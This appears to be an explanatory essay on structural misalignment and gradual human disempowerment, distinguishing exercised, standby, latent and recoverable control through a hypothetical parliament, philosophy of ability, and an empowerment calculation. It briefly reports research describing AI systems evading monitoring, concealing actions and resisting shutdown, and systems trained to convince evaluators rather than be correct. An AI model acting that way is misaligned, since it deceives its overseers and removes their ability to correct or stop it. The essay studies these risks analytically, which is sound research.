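# Unused capacity and exercised control: how to judge whether humans still steer a society shaped by AI

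## How a society can be misaligned when no single AI system is

Structural misalignment occurs when a society's systems together produce outcomes its people do not want, even if no single AI system is at fault. The word "misalignment" comes from AI research, where it usually describes a defect in one system, but some researchers now apply it to economies, states and cultures that rely on many AI systems. One way to judge whether a society is structurally misaligned is to ask whether people still control where it is going. This is hard to answer because a parliament or an electorate can have the power to change an outcome and never use it.

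### One system and many

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines an AI system as aligned if it tends to act as people intend and to respect their values or norms. The people in question may be the system's developer, its users, one community or the whole of society. A misaligned system tends to behave in ways that conflict with what those people intend or value.

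Developers may give an AI system a goal that only imperfectly represents what they want, a failure known as goal misspecification. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A system may also draw the wrong general lesson from its training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One team trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the team moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In both experiments, the behaviour could be compared with what somebody had intended, and there was one identifiable system to correct.

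In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They apply this definition both to AI systems and to what they call societal systems, such as markets and governments. They leave open whether a society that is well aligned in this sense is also just. By their definition, a society can become less aligned even while every AI system in it successfully follows the local specification of its goals.

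Safety engineers know a version of this problem from studying accidents. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use a hazard analysis method that looks for danger in the interactions between components as well as in broken ones. They point out that each AI in a larger system might operate exactly as its developers trained it, and the whole might still be hazardous. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex and tightly coupled systems can turn minor failures into catastrophes even when the parts appear to work as intended. Chin gives the example of a highly optimised global supply chain in which a small disruption sets off a general collapse.

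Structural misalignment can occur without a collapse that people would notice. It also differs from the danger of relying too heavily on one product, which the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a "single point of failure". If banks, hospitals and public agencies all depend on the same model, a flaw in it can disrupt them all at once. The remedy there begins with the flawed model, whereas in a structurally misaligned society an inspector could check every AI system and find nothing to repair.

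### How AI could loosen people's hold on their institutions

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of how a society might get there. They start by observing that present-day economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and that nothing guarantees this. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Most of the economy therefore still consists of people producing things for other people.

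Two mechanisms keep economies, states and cultures in line with what people want. The explicit one is what people do to influence outcomes, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or buying from its competitor. The implicit one works without anybody intending it. These systems need human labour and thought to run, so they cannot stray too far from human needs. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has reasons to educate them and keep their cooperation. A set of beliefs that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit mechanism matters more, and that people underrate it because nobody has seen a society without it.

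AI could weaken both mechanisms. If machines do most of the work, the systems need people less, which weakens the implicit mechanism. The explicit one weakens too. A strike loses its force when the employer can run the plant without the strikers, consumers with smaller incomes have less spending to redirect, and voters may struggle to criticise laws that AI systems drafted and only AI systems can readily interpret. The paper's nearest precedent is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil revenue or similar income and can therefore be less responsive to its citizens.

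Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seeks power and no person plans the result. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that delegates more, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture cannot be relied on to check one another. The state could rein in an economy that had stopped serving people, but the links between these systems carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes for decades. A remedy in one system may also move the problem to another. Suppose the state taxes AI profits and pays an income to people whose jobs have gone. Those people now depend on the state for their living, so the economy serves them only if the state does, and the state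 no longer depends on their taxes.

The most extreme outcome of this process is what the paper calls absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Relative disempowerment is milder but harder to recognize. People might be wealthier than before, with less crime and better public services, and elections would still take place. But people would influence a shrinking share of what happens, and there would be little sign of this in the formal institutions.

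This argument rests more on mechanisms and historical analogies than on measurement, and its forecast depends on AI replacing people across most kinds of work. Employment figures so far do not show such replacement across whole economies. Bengio and colleagues report national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment, although other research found declines among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about whether much broader replacement will follow.

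The starting point is also open to doubt. Societies that relied entirely on human labour have practised slavery and genocide, so being needed has not protected everyone. Kulveit and colleagues concede that history contains outcomes most people would now find abhorrent. They answer that the systems responsible still relied on people, which left people with some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to support basic needs. On this account, reliance on people limits how bad things can get, but still allows great harm. Whether or not AI ever takes over most labour, though, a society can drift away from what its people want through the combined effect of systems that each do their job.

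### Active and passive loss of control

Much of the literature on AI risk discusses control in terms of losing it. Bengio and colleagues describe loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by evading monitoring, concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, which requires no resistance from any system, broad adoption erodes human control because people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions of society.

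Barrett and colleagues describe the passive form as people ceasing, for various reasons, to exercise meaningful oversight over AI systems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give some of these reasons in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become so complex or opaque that effective oversight is no longer practical.

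Researchers have examined the active form more closely than the passive form. Bengio and colleagues devote their chapter on loss of control to the active form and cover the passive form only partly, in a chapter on human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that there is supporting evidence but it has serious limitations. The label is not an estimate of probability. They considered only systems available up to mid-2025 and did not assess passive loss of control.

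The limited evidence on the passive form mostly concerns individuals. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people labelling data with AI assistance were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Their review calls the step from individual effects to society-wide ones highly speculative and says that methods for measuring effects on that scale are lacking.

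Passive loss of control is closer to structural misalignment than other forms of loss of control are, since neither requires an AI system to resist human control, but each can occur without the other. A society might stop overseeing its AI systems and still get good results for years. It might also employ thousands of diligent overseers, each responsible for one system, while the combined outcome, which nobody is responsible for, drifts away from what people want.

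The general definition of loss of control depends on whether people can regain control, while the passive form, as Barrett and colleagues word it, depends on what people do. Somebody who has stopped supervising a system but could resume tomorrow has therefore lost control under the passive definition but not under the general one.

### Why judge by control and not by a goal

An engineer can check whether a single AI system is aligned by comparing its behaviour with what the developer intended. A society has no developer, and its members want different things. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the systems they discuss have no external reference points for measuring alignment.

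Asking people whether they are satisfied is a limited test, because culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. In the paper's example, many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea that individual freedom is a central source of human flourishing wrong or incomprehensible. If AI systems come to produce much of what people read and watch, a survey that finds widespread contentment might partly measure the effect of that material. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that simply giving people more direct influence over government would solve the problem, since it could leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. They think it is still an open question what it means for large, complex systems to serve the interests of individuals.

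These difficulties are a reason to ask instead whether people can steer their society, meaning change large social outcomes on purpose. An observer can ask this without first deciding which outcomes are right. And if people turn out to have wanted the wrong thing, a society that can still steer has a chance to correct the mistake. Kulveit and colleagues partly take this approach. They describe disempowered people as unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and their proposed measures include the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount of money that AI systems spend unsupervised.

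The test is limited because people can be in control without getting what they want. They can steer badly, and a majority can steer against a minority. An automated administration that nobody could redirect might also, for a while, give people just what they would have chosen. Uuk and colleagues make a similar distinction for single systems, noting that safety measures may keep an unaligned system under control. Human control is therefore better evidence about whether a society could correct its course than about whether its present course is good.

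The kind of control an observer looks for also matters. The description of disempowerment just given concerns what people are able to do, while a count of corporate decisions records what they actually do. The two will agree in many cases, but a hypothetical one shows how much they can differ.

### A country that has never used its power

In a hypothetical country, AI systems allocate electricity, credit and the public budget. Parliament may suspend any of them by ordinary law but has not done so in twenty years.

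Suppose the credit system lends where repayment is most likely, the electricity system prioritizes places where power yields the most output, and the budget system funds services where most people will use them. A factory closes in a remote district. Lending there becomes riskier, so credit tightens. The remaining firms produce less and get lower priority for electricity. Families leave, and the budget system closes the school because it has too few pupils, which makes lending there riskier still. The same thing happens elsewhere. Two decades later, large parts of the country are nearly empty. No party ever proposed this, and most citizens regret it. Auditors find that each of the three systems has met its specification throughout, yet the country is structurally misaligned.

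Whether humans control this society depends on which kind of control is meant. They appear to have latent capacity, the ability to redirect an outcome whether or not anyone ever uses it, because the law is in force and a majority of members could halt any of the systems with one vote. But they have not had exercised control, the direction people actually give, since parliament has not intervened once in twenty years while the systems decided where the loans, the power and the money should go. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact in the record and still give opposite answers if they were looking for different kinds of control.

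The case raises three questions. The first is whether a capacity that nobody uses counts as control. Parliament may have left the power unused because its members were content for most of those years, or because they had stopped thinking of suspension as an option. The second is whether anyone can assess the capacity without using it. The surest test would be to switch off the system that allocates the country's electricity, and few governments would do that for an audit. The third is whether the capacity weakens over time. The statute has not changed, but the officials who once allocated electricity by hand may have retired long ago, and perhaps nobody now in parliament has ever drafted a suspension.

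## Having control and exercising it

The two observers of the hypothetical country can disagree because everyday English uses "control" both for something people have and for something they do. People say a driver is in control on an empty, straight road, where she barely moves the wheel, and that she took control when she steered out of a skid. Judging a whole society requires more precise terms.

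### One parliament in four situations

Consider the AI system that funds schools in that country, and suppose parliament can overrule it.

Exercised control is the direction people actually give to outcomes. Parliament has exercised it if a committee reads the AI system's draft budget every spring and strikes out any closure that would leave a district without a school. Some schools are then open because members decided they should be.

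Standby control means watching a process and intervening only if it leaves the wanted course. Suppose the committee reads the draft each spring and would strike out any closure of a rural school the same day, but the system has never proposed one in twenty years. The committee has standby control over rural schools because it has a course in mind, would notice a departure from it and would act, but it has not exercised that control.

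People have latent capacity if they could still redirect the outcome as things stand now, even though nobody is watching. Suppose the committee stops meeting, nobody reads the drafts, and most members have no view about rural schools. But the law still lets parliament overrule the system, a majority could vote to do so, and the education ministry still employs people who can draw up a school budget without the system. This parliament has latent capacity but no standby control. If the system proposed to close the last school in a district tomorrow, the school would close, although members could have saved it.

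Recoverable capacity is an ability that people lack now but could rebuild with time and effort. Suppose the ministry's budget staff have retired without being replaced. Parliament can still vote to overrule the system, but the vote would leave the country with no school budget instead of a different one. Members would need perhaps three years to hire and train new staff. Until then, their capacity to redirect school funding is recoverable but not latent.

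These conditions overlap. A committee that strikes out closures every spring also has the latent capacity to do so, and anyone standing by to act must be able to act. The line between latent and recoverable capacity depends on how much time the situation allows. Three years of training may be fast enough for a government planning a railway but much too slow for one whose electricity grid is failing. An observer therefore has to choose a time span before using either term.

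Control also varies by group and by level, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. One group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. A transport minister who leaves the timetable to software has given up control at a low level, but may still decide which towns have a railway. Conversely, members of parliament might be able to adjust the credit, electricity and budget systems one by one, yet have no means of deciding whether the remote districts empty out, which depends on all three together. So it means little to call a society "in control" without saying who controls which outcome.

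### Power, its use and its resources

Political scientists have long wanted to measure who holds power, but power is hard to observe directly. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss described two mistakes people make when they look for something easier to observe. He drew on the philosopher Anthony Kenny's distinction between a power, its exercise, and its vehicle, which is the ingredient or feature that gives a thing the power. Whisky has the power to intoxicate even in a closed bottle. The exercise begins when somebody drinks it, and the vehicle is the alcohol.

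The exercise fallacy is the mistake of equating a power with its use. For example, a researcher might list the important decisions in a city, count who got their way and conclude that nobody else had any power. By the same reasoning, a parliament that has never suspended an AI system would have no power to suspend one until it voted to. But if such a vote succeeds, it is because members already had the power to pass it.

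The vehicle fallacy equates a power with the resources that usually provide it. The mistake is tempting because an auditor can list resources such as a statute, a budget or a switch. But people may have the resources and still be unable to act, even when nothing is wrong with the resources themselves. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) considers somebody who has the means to interfere in another person's basic liberties, such as where to live or whom to associate with, but does not know it. He says this person has a "material power" of interfering but, strictly speaking, is unable to interfere. A parliament whose members had all forgotten that the law lets them suspend an AI system would be in the same position. It would have a statute but no latent capacity, though a clerk could restore that capacity by reminding the members of the law.

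Past uses and available resources are still evidence of control. If parliament suspended a system last year without serious disruption, that is a good reason to think it could do so again. A trained reserve staff is another, but neither is conclusive. The suspension may have succeeded by luck, and the reserve staff may have trained on software that the ministry no longer uses.

Morriss also separated ability from ableness. Ability is what someone can do when conditions are suitable, while ableness is what they can do in the conditions they actually face. In his example, poor people have the ability to eat caviar, since they can chew and digest it as well as rich people can, but they lack the ableness because they cannot afford it.

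Latent capacity, as defined here, is a kind of ableness, because it concerns what people can do as things stand. A retired grid engineer may still have the ability to balance supply and demand by hand, but she cannot redirect any electricity unless somebody lets her into a control room that still has manual controls. A government can fairly quickly give access to people who still have the skill. If nobody has the skill any more, the capacity is still recoverable, but the government has to train people first.

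### Influence, direction and standing by

In Pettit's theory of democracy, control requires more than making a difference, which almost everybody does. A commentary on his work from IEET, a think tank concerned with the ethics of new technology, illustrates this with a man who stands in the middle of the road and waves his arms. He influences the traffic because drivers change what they do, but he does not control it unless they recognise some meaning and authority in his signals. A police officer making the same gestures can direct cars where she wants.

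Thomas Simpson, a critic of Pettit, states the condition more exactly in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). One person controls another's power to interfere when the other can use it only on terms the first imposes and in a direction the first has the influence to determine. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice, but he controls the restriction because she is following his terms. If she made him wait just as long because he annoyed her, or because she thought it would be good for him, he would have no control over the restriction.

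The same outcome can therefore come about with or without control, including when an AI system produces it. Suppose the credit system lends generously in a remote district. If parliament required this, then parliament directed the outcome. But if the system lends there because borrowers have happened to repay their loans, people got what they wanted by luck, and the lending will stop when the repayments do.

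In the arrangement with the key, the drinker set his terms in advance and does nothing while his friend makes him wait. Similarly, the parliament in the hypothetical country exercised control when it approved the specifications of the three AI systems, and the systems have since carried out its wishes on the matters those specifications covered. But no specification covered the emptying of the remote districts, so following the specifications could not put that outcome under anyone's direction. Control is exercised at a particular time and over particular matters, so a decision made twenty years ago may direct only some of what happens today.

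Pettit also thinks somebody can be in charge without intervening. In *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status*, he compares this to riding a horse with slack reins. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider can pull on the reins at any time. His main example is Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law allows her husband, Thorvald, to decide whether she may leave the house, whom she may see and which church she may attend. Thorvald adores her and lets her choose for herself. He may even wish he did not have the power. In Pettit's view he is still her master, because she can do as she wishes only as long as he is willing.

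The image of slack reins fits two different riders. One wants to get home and leaves the horse alone because she sees that it is taking the right road. If it took a wrong turn, she would pull. The other has no destination and is not watching the road. She could pull on the reins, but no turn the horse took would make her do so. The first rider has standby control over the route, while the second has only latent capacity. Thorvald is in the same position as the second rider, since he has no course in mind for Nora and is not checking whether she follows one.

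When Pettit writes about democracy, he asks citizens to be more like the first rider. *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (Pettit, 2025) defines democracy as a system that gives citizens an adequate and equal degree of control over government. Pettit first requires a government that is controllable by the people, which he thinks calls for a constitution with checks and balances and the rule of law. He then asks separately which institutions citizens can use to control it. They can actively contest what the government does, through the media, the courts or street protest, or they can be on standby, "poised to protest" if they see an abuse. They can also rely on others to keep watch for them, such as independent campaign groups and inspectorates. Pettit (2024) adds that citizens who can amend a constitution have some derived control over whatever measures it imposes.

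A controllable government that nobody watches would therefore meet only the first of these requirements. Thorvald, by contrast, needs only to have the legal power and know that he has it. The two standards are compatible because they serve different purposes. Nora's case is about dependence, and she depends on Thorvald's goodwill whether or not he ever thinks about which church she attends. But it would be odd to say that he chooses her church. Somebody who asks whether people steer their society is asking about direction, so the difference between the two riders matters. Philosophers disagree about whether standing by, ready to intervene, is enough for control, and they disagree even more about whether the capacity to intervene is enough by itself.

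### Control as an ability and as an activity

Chin and colleagues complain that researchers discuss losing control of AI at length without establishing what control is. They define it as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals", where a goal is a state of the world that somebody desires, or a set of such states. In the full version they add that the goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise.

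Control in this sense means getting what one wants, and commanding other things is only one way to do that. In one example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry after a good harvest. People might therefore keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling every AI system involved. They can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, since disruption may be enough. Both points fit structural misalignment, where the problem lies in the combined outcome.

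Taken by itself, Chin and colleagues' definition makes control an ability. A parliament that would succeed if it tried is in control, even if it has not tried for twenty years. But their account of what being in control requires reads more like a description of an activity. The people or organisation in control must be able to keep setting and resetting their goals. They need a control loop that senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, and this loop should run continually until they reach the goal. They also need what cyberneticists call requisite variety, a wide enough range of responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of the system's different parts must fit together well enough.

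A parliament that has stopped watching school funding may still be in control of it on the ability reading, because it could set a goal and start the loop, but it is not in control on the activity reading, because no loop is running.

Standby control satisfies both readings. A thermostat is in control of a room's temperature on a mild day when the heating never comes on, because it keeps measuring and would switch the heating on if the room got cold. Likewise, a committee that reads every draft budget and finds nothing to strike out is still checking and deciding, even though it has not needed to intervene. An unplugged thermostat could control the temperature if somebody plugged it in, but it is not doing so now.

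Much of the tension comes from the word "reliably" in the definition. Whether people lose control by not exercising it depends partly on whether the outcome they want needs constant correction. A parliament that reads no drafts could save any particular school it heard about, but it could not make sure that every district keeps a school, because some schools would close before members found out. For that goal, parliament loses part of its ability when it stops reading drafts. Other goals, such as abolishing the budget system, need only a single act at a time of parliament's choosing. Parliament might still be able to do that after decades of inattention, provided it still had the staff to take over.

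By this definition, a parliament can also lack control because it has stopped forming goals. In the third version of the school case, most members had no view about rural schools. If they just have not thought about the subject lately, they could still set a goal at their next meeting. If they can no longer imagine people deciding the school map, the problem is deeper. Chin and colleagues include this kind of failure among the ways of losing control. People may lose the ability to set goals in one domain, or give up on a goal the first time they fail to reach it.

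### Little influence now and permanent loss

Humans may exercise little control in a society where AI systems make most decisions, but that does not show that the loss is permanent. Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki (2026) distinguish these two claims in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it. People in this condition might be alive and prosperous.

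They describe a possible path in which people transfer important authority to AI systems, their own meaningful agency then erodes, and they finally lose any realistic means of getting it back. Each stage needs its own evidence. Delegation does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people who delegate may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

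The first stage reduces exercised control, and the later stages remove latent capacity and then recoverable capacity. A count of the decisions that AI systems make is evidence about the first stage only. Kulveit and colleagues proposed the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems as a measure of disempowerment. That fraction might be 90% in a country whose companies could take back all of those decisions within a month, and 50% in a country whose companies could never take them back. The first country would look more disempowered, although only the second is unable to change course.

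Permanent loss of a capacity is much harder to show than delegation. Showing that a capacity is gone for good means ruling out every realistic way of rebuilding it, including ways nobody has tried. Estimating how long recovery would take and what it would require is easier, and more useful to a government, which can still act when the recovery time is growing from months to years.

Sienicki and Sienicki also define a "capability-control gap" as the consequential capabilities of AI systems minus the combined capacity of people and institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is shorthand that nobody can calculate. Information theory does offer a way to measure control, at least in simple cases.

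### Measuring what people could change and what they do change

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, AI researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed empowerment as a measure of control that would apply to any agent, whatever its goals. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could convey to its later sensor readings. To apply this to a parliament, one can replace the sensor readings with the outcome in question.

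Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. An agent that can choose among eight doors, each leading to a different room, has an empowerment of three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no answers to pick out one room in eight. If all eight doors lead to the same room, its empowerment is zero, because its choice of door doesn't affect where it ends up.

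The maximum amount of information an agent's actions could carry measures how much control the agent has. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity when they apply it to telephone lines and radio links. How much control the agent exercises is the amount of information its actions do carry, which depends on how it behaves.

Suppose an AI system makes a long series of decisions about schools, and people can leave each decision alone or override it. Leaving it alone never changes the outcome. An override changes the outcome with probability *s* and otherwise fails, for example because the ministry lacks the staff to carry it out.

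Let *p* be the share of decisions that people override. The outcome then changes in a share *ps* of all decisions. Write H(*x*) for the uncertainty about an event that has probability *x*:

H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂ (1 − *x*)

Before anybody knows what people did, the uncertainty about whether the outcome changed is H(*ps*). Learning that they left the decision alone removes all of it, because the outcome certainly did not change. Learning that they overrode it leaves an uncertainty of H(*s*) about whether the override worked, and this happens in a share *p* of decisions. The information that people's actions carry to the outcome is what they knew too little of before, minus what remains unknown afterwards:

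information per decision = H(*ps*) − *p* × H(*s*)

If an override works nine times in ten (*s* = 0.9) and people use it once in 100 decisions, it changes the outcome in 0.9% of decisions. The initial uncertainty about whether the outcome changes is about 0.074 bits per decision. Knowing whether people used the override reduces this to 0.01 × 0.469, or about 0.005 bits. Their actions therefore carry about 0.07 bits per decision.

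The capacity is the largest amount of information that any value of *p* gives. For an override that works nine times in ten, the best *p* is about 46%, and the capacity is about 0.76 bits. It is less than one bit because an unchanged outcome could mean that nobody intervened or that somebody did and failed. For an override that works one time in ten, the best *p* is about 37%, and the capacity is about 0.05 bits.

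| How often people override | Bits per decision if overrides work 9 times in 10 | Bits per decision if overrides work 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Once in 100 decisions | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| At the rate that carries the most information | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

Two parliaments that never override an AI system both carry zero information, yet one may have about fourteen times the capacity of the other. Judging them only by the information they carry would commit Morriss's exercise fallacy. The capacity figure also guards against the vehicle fallacy, because even if both parliaments have the same statute, *s* is lower in the one that can no longer carry out what it votes for.

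When people override only one decision in 100, their actions still carry about 9% of the maximum information they could carry about the outcome, because an unusual action provides more information than a routine one.

The information carried is a poor measure of exercised control in other respects, though. Suppose members toss a coin before each decision and override the decision if it lands heads. With an override that works nine times in ten, they carry about 0.76 bits, almost exactly the maximum, but they aren't steering towards anything, like the man waving his arms in the road. The formula measures influence but leaves out Pettit's requirement of a direction. A parliament that overrides every decision also scores zero, the same as one that never does, because information depends on variation and neither parliament's behaviour varies.

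The measure also cannot distinguish a committee that reads every draft from a parliament that has stopped reading them. If neither has ever intervened, both carry no information, and if their overrides would work equally well, both have the same capacity. They differ in how they would respond to a bad proposal. To capture this difference, the calculation would need to include the proposals as well as the overrides and outcomes, and someone would have to find out what each body would do about proposals it has never seen.

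The capacity figure is also limited, because calculating it requires assuming that people can override at whatever rate carries the most information, and therefore that they can choose to override at all.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, proposes giving AI agents the objective of increasing human power. The proposed measure is related to empowerment, but it is based on how well people could achieve a wide variety of possible goals rather than on a count of bits. It accounts for people's imperfect reasoning and the social norms they follow. When individuals' power is combined, power that is unequally spread or at risk counts for less. The AI agent should maximise the result only "softly", favouring actions that increase human power without pushing the number as high as it will go.

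This objective concerns what people could do. An AI agent that achieved it would keep many options open for the people around it, but they might never take any of them. Even if the hypothetical country had had such agents for all twenty years, and its parliament could have reopened any school, the remote districts could still have emptied out.

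## What "could redirect if they chose" requires

People have latent capacity when they could redirect an outcome if they chose to. The override calculation was based on the assumption that they could make that choice. But a parliament might have the law, the votes and the staff it needs and still be unable to choose. Philosophers have examined the same condition in the abilities of individuals, and many of their puzzle cases have counterparts in parliaments and electorates.

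### Would they succeed if they tried?

According to the conditional analysis of ability, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Other versions replace "tried" with "chose" or "wanted". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds the idea in David Hume, who described liberty as a power to act or not to act, as the will determines.

The analysis gives the right answer in most everyday cases. It also suits an auditor, who can check whether grid operators would obey a vote to suspend the electricity system and doesn't need to ask whether members of parliament want such a vote.

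Someone who would succeed if they tried may still be unable to try. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, since nothing is wrong with his hand, but he cannot make that choice, so he cannot touch them. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, discuss a similar case in which Betty is in a coma. She would raise her arm if she tried, because she could only try if she were awake.

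Suppose that in the hypothetical country a botched switch to manual control once cut the power to several hospitals. Members of parliament are so afraid of repeating this that none of them can bring themselves to propose a suspension, though the operators would carry one out if parliament voted for it. A closer parallel to Betty's coma is a parliament whose scheduling software selects which motions come to a vote and never lists one to suspend an AI system. Both parliaments satisfy the conditional analysis, even though neither can suspend an AI system.

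Donald Davidson tried to repair the analysis by replacing trying with having desires and beliefs that would make the action reasonable, but the man with the aversion cannot have the desire either. Christopher Peacocke added that the possibility of trying must be close, meaning that nobody could safely rely on the person not trying. Everyone can rely on the man never reaching for the red candy, so on this account he lacks the ability. The *Abilities* entry objects that his aversion might be an unpredictable mood. He cannot take the candy while the mood lasts, but the possibility that he will try is still close because the mood could lift at any moment.

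This objection matters less for institutions, because an observer has to choose a time span before assessing their capacity anyway. A parliament that panics for a week after a power cut cannot suspend the electricity system that week, but it may still be able to within the year.

Kadri Vihvelin treats an ability as a bundle of dispositions, which may include dispositions to reason and to form intentions in response to what one wants and believes. Vetter and Jaster reply that a coma might leave all these mechanisms intact but prevent anything from triggering them. They argue that, in at least one important sense of "ability", an agent must be able to initiate the action. Competent members and a working chamber are therefore not enough to give a parliament this kind of ability if no member can get a motion onto the agenda.

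The conditional analysis also fails in the other direction, because people can have an ability and still fail when they try. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt. Anthony Kenny pointed out that a hopeless darts player may also hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to do so. Parliament's capacity to suspend AI systems therefore depends on whether it would usually succeed, since one failed suspension would not show that it lacks the capacity and one success might be luck.

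### Capacities that are blocked or disappear

Philosophers say that a trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet, has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability. She would have both if she were standing at the service line with a racquet and ball. This resembles Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness. In the hypothetical country, parliament keeps its general ability to overrule the budget system during its summer recess. But if the system closes a school in August and nobody can recall the members before September, parliament lacks the specific ability to save that school.

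Something may also block an ability without destroying it, which philosophers call masking. Vetter and Jaster's example is somebody who can do a handstand but is drunk, or is standing on a shaky boat. Similarly, a fragile glass in thick packaging is still fragile, even though it would not break if somebody struck it. The education ministry's capacity to draw up a school budget might be masked during a three-month software upgrade that locks staff out of the enrolment records. The staff would keep their skills and could resume work as soon as the upgrade ended. How much this matters depends on how long the mask lasts and who can remove it. If parliament can order the ministry to restore the old software overnight, parliament has lost very little. If only the company that supplies the budget system can give the staff access, parliament's capacity depends on that company.

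Other capacities disappear when somebody tries to use them. The philosopher C. B. Martin described a device attached to a live wire that makes the wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, but nobody who touches it gets a shock. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis calls such a disposition "finkish", meaning it would vanish straight away if put to the test. He adds that the device need not work instantly, because a disposition often takes time to have its effect. A fast circuit-breaker can cut the current after it has started to flow but before it kills anybody.

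Parliamentary procedure can be so slow that a capacity is lost before parliament can use it. Suppose the contract for the electricity system lets its supplier withdraw the software for manual control seven days after any member proposes a suspension, and a suspension needs six weeks of debate. The operators could take over the grid on an ordinary day, but parliament couldn't complete a suspension because the operators would no longer have the software by the time it voted.

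Lewis would probably say this parliament has the capacity until somebody proposes a suspension. In one of his examples, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to protect it if anybody strikes it. Lewis thinks the glass is still fragile, because it is physically identical to unprotected glasses from the same production line. By the same reasoning, two parliaments with the same laws, staff and equipment would have the same capacity, even if only one had signed the supplier's contract.

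Even if that is the right way to describe a glass, it is a poor way to judge whether people can steer, because a parliament that loses its capacity whenever it begins to use it cannot redirect anything. Lewis also describes the reverse case, in which something lacks a disposition but would gain it when tested. A ministry might have no reserve operators on its payroll, but an emergency law might bring trained retirees back within a day of a proposed suspension. If they would arrive in time, parliament can redirect the grid, although anyone who checked only the ministry's current staff would conclude that it could not.

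The obstacle may come from inside the institution, for instance if Parliament's own rules end any debate on an AI system when share prices fall. Some philosophers would say that an object with such a built-in obstacle lacks the disposition, but Lauren Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones too. For a parliament, the practical question is whether members could change the rule before the debate ended.

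### Unable or unwilling

If a horror of blackouts can deprive a parliament of its capacity, perhaps ordinary indifference can too. The philosopher David Estlund gives reasons to doubt this in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011). He argues that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. A man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside may say he is too selfish to stop, but he would succeed if he tried, so he is able to stop but unwilling. Even if everyone else were just as selfish, they would all still be able to stop.

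Estlund's wording accounts for the missed putt, because a good golfer tends to succeed even if she misses this time, but not for the red candies, because the man with the aversion would also succeed if he tried. Estlund is mainly concerned with what morality can require of people, which is a different question from an observer's question of whether a society could change course. A theory of justice may reasonably require more of people than they are ever likely to do.

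In one version of the hypothetical country, the electorate is apathetic. Most citizens regret that the remote districts are emptying, but few of them vote, and no candidate campaigns on the subject. We assume for now that citizens could act together if they all wanted to. On Estlund's account, they have the capacity to change the school budget but are unwilling to do so. On Peacocke's account, whether they have that capacity depends on whether anyone can safely rely on their never trying.

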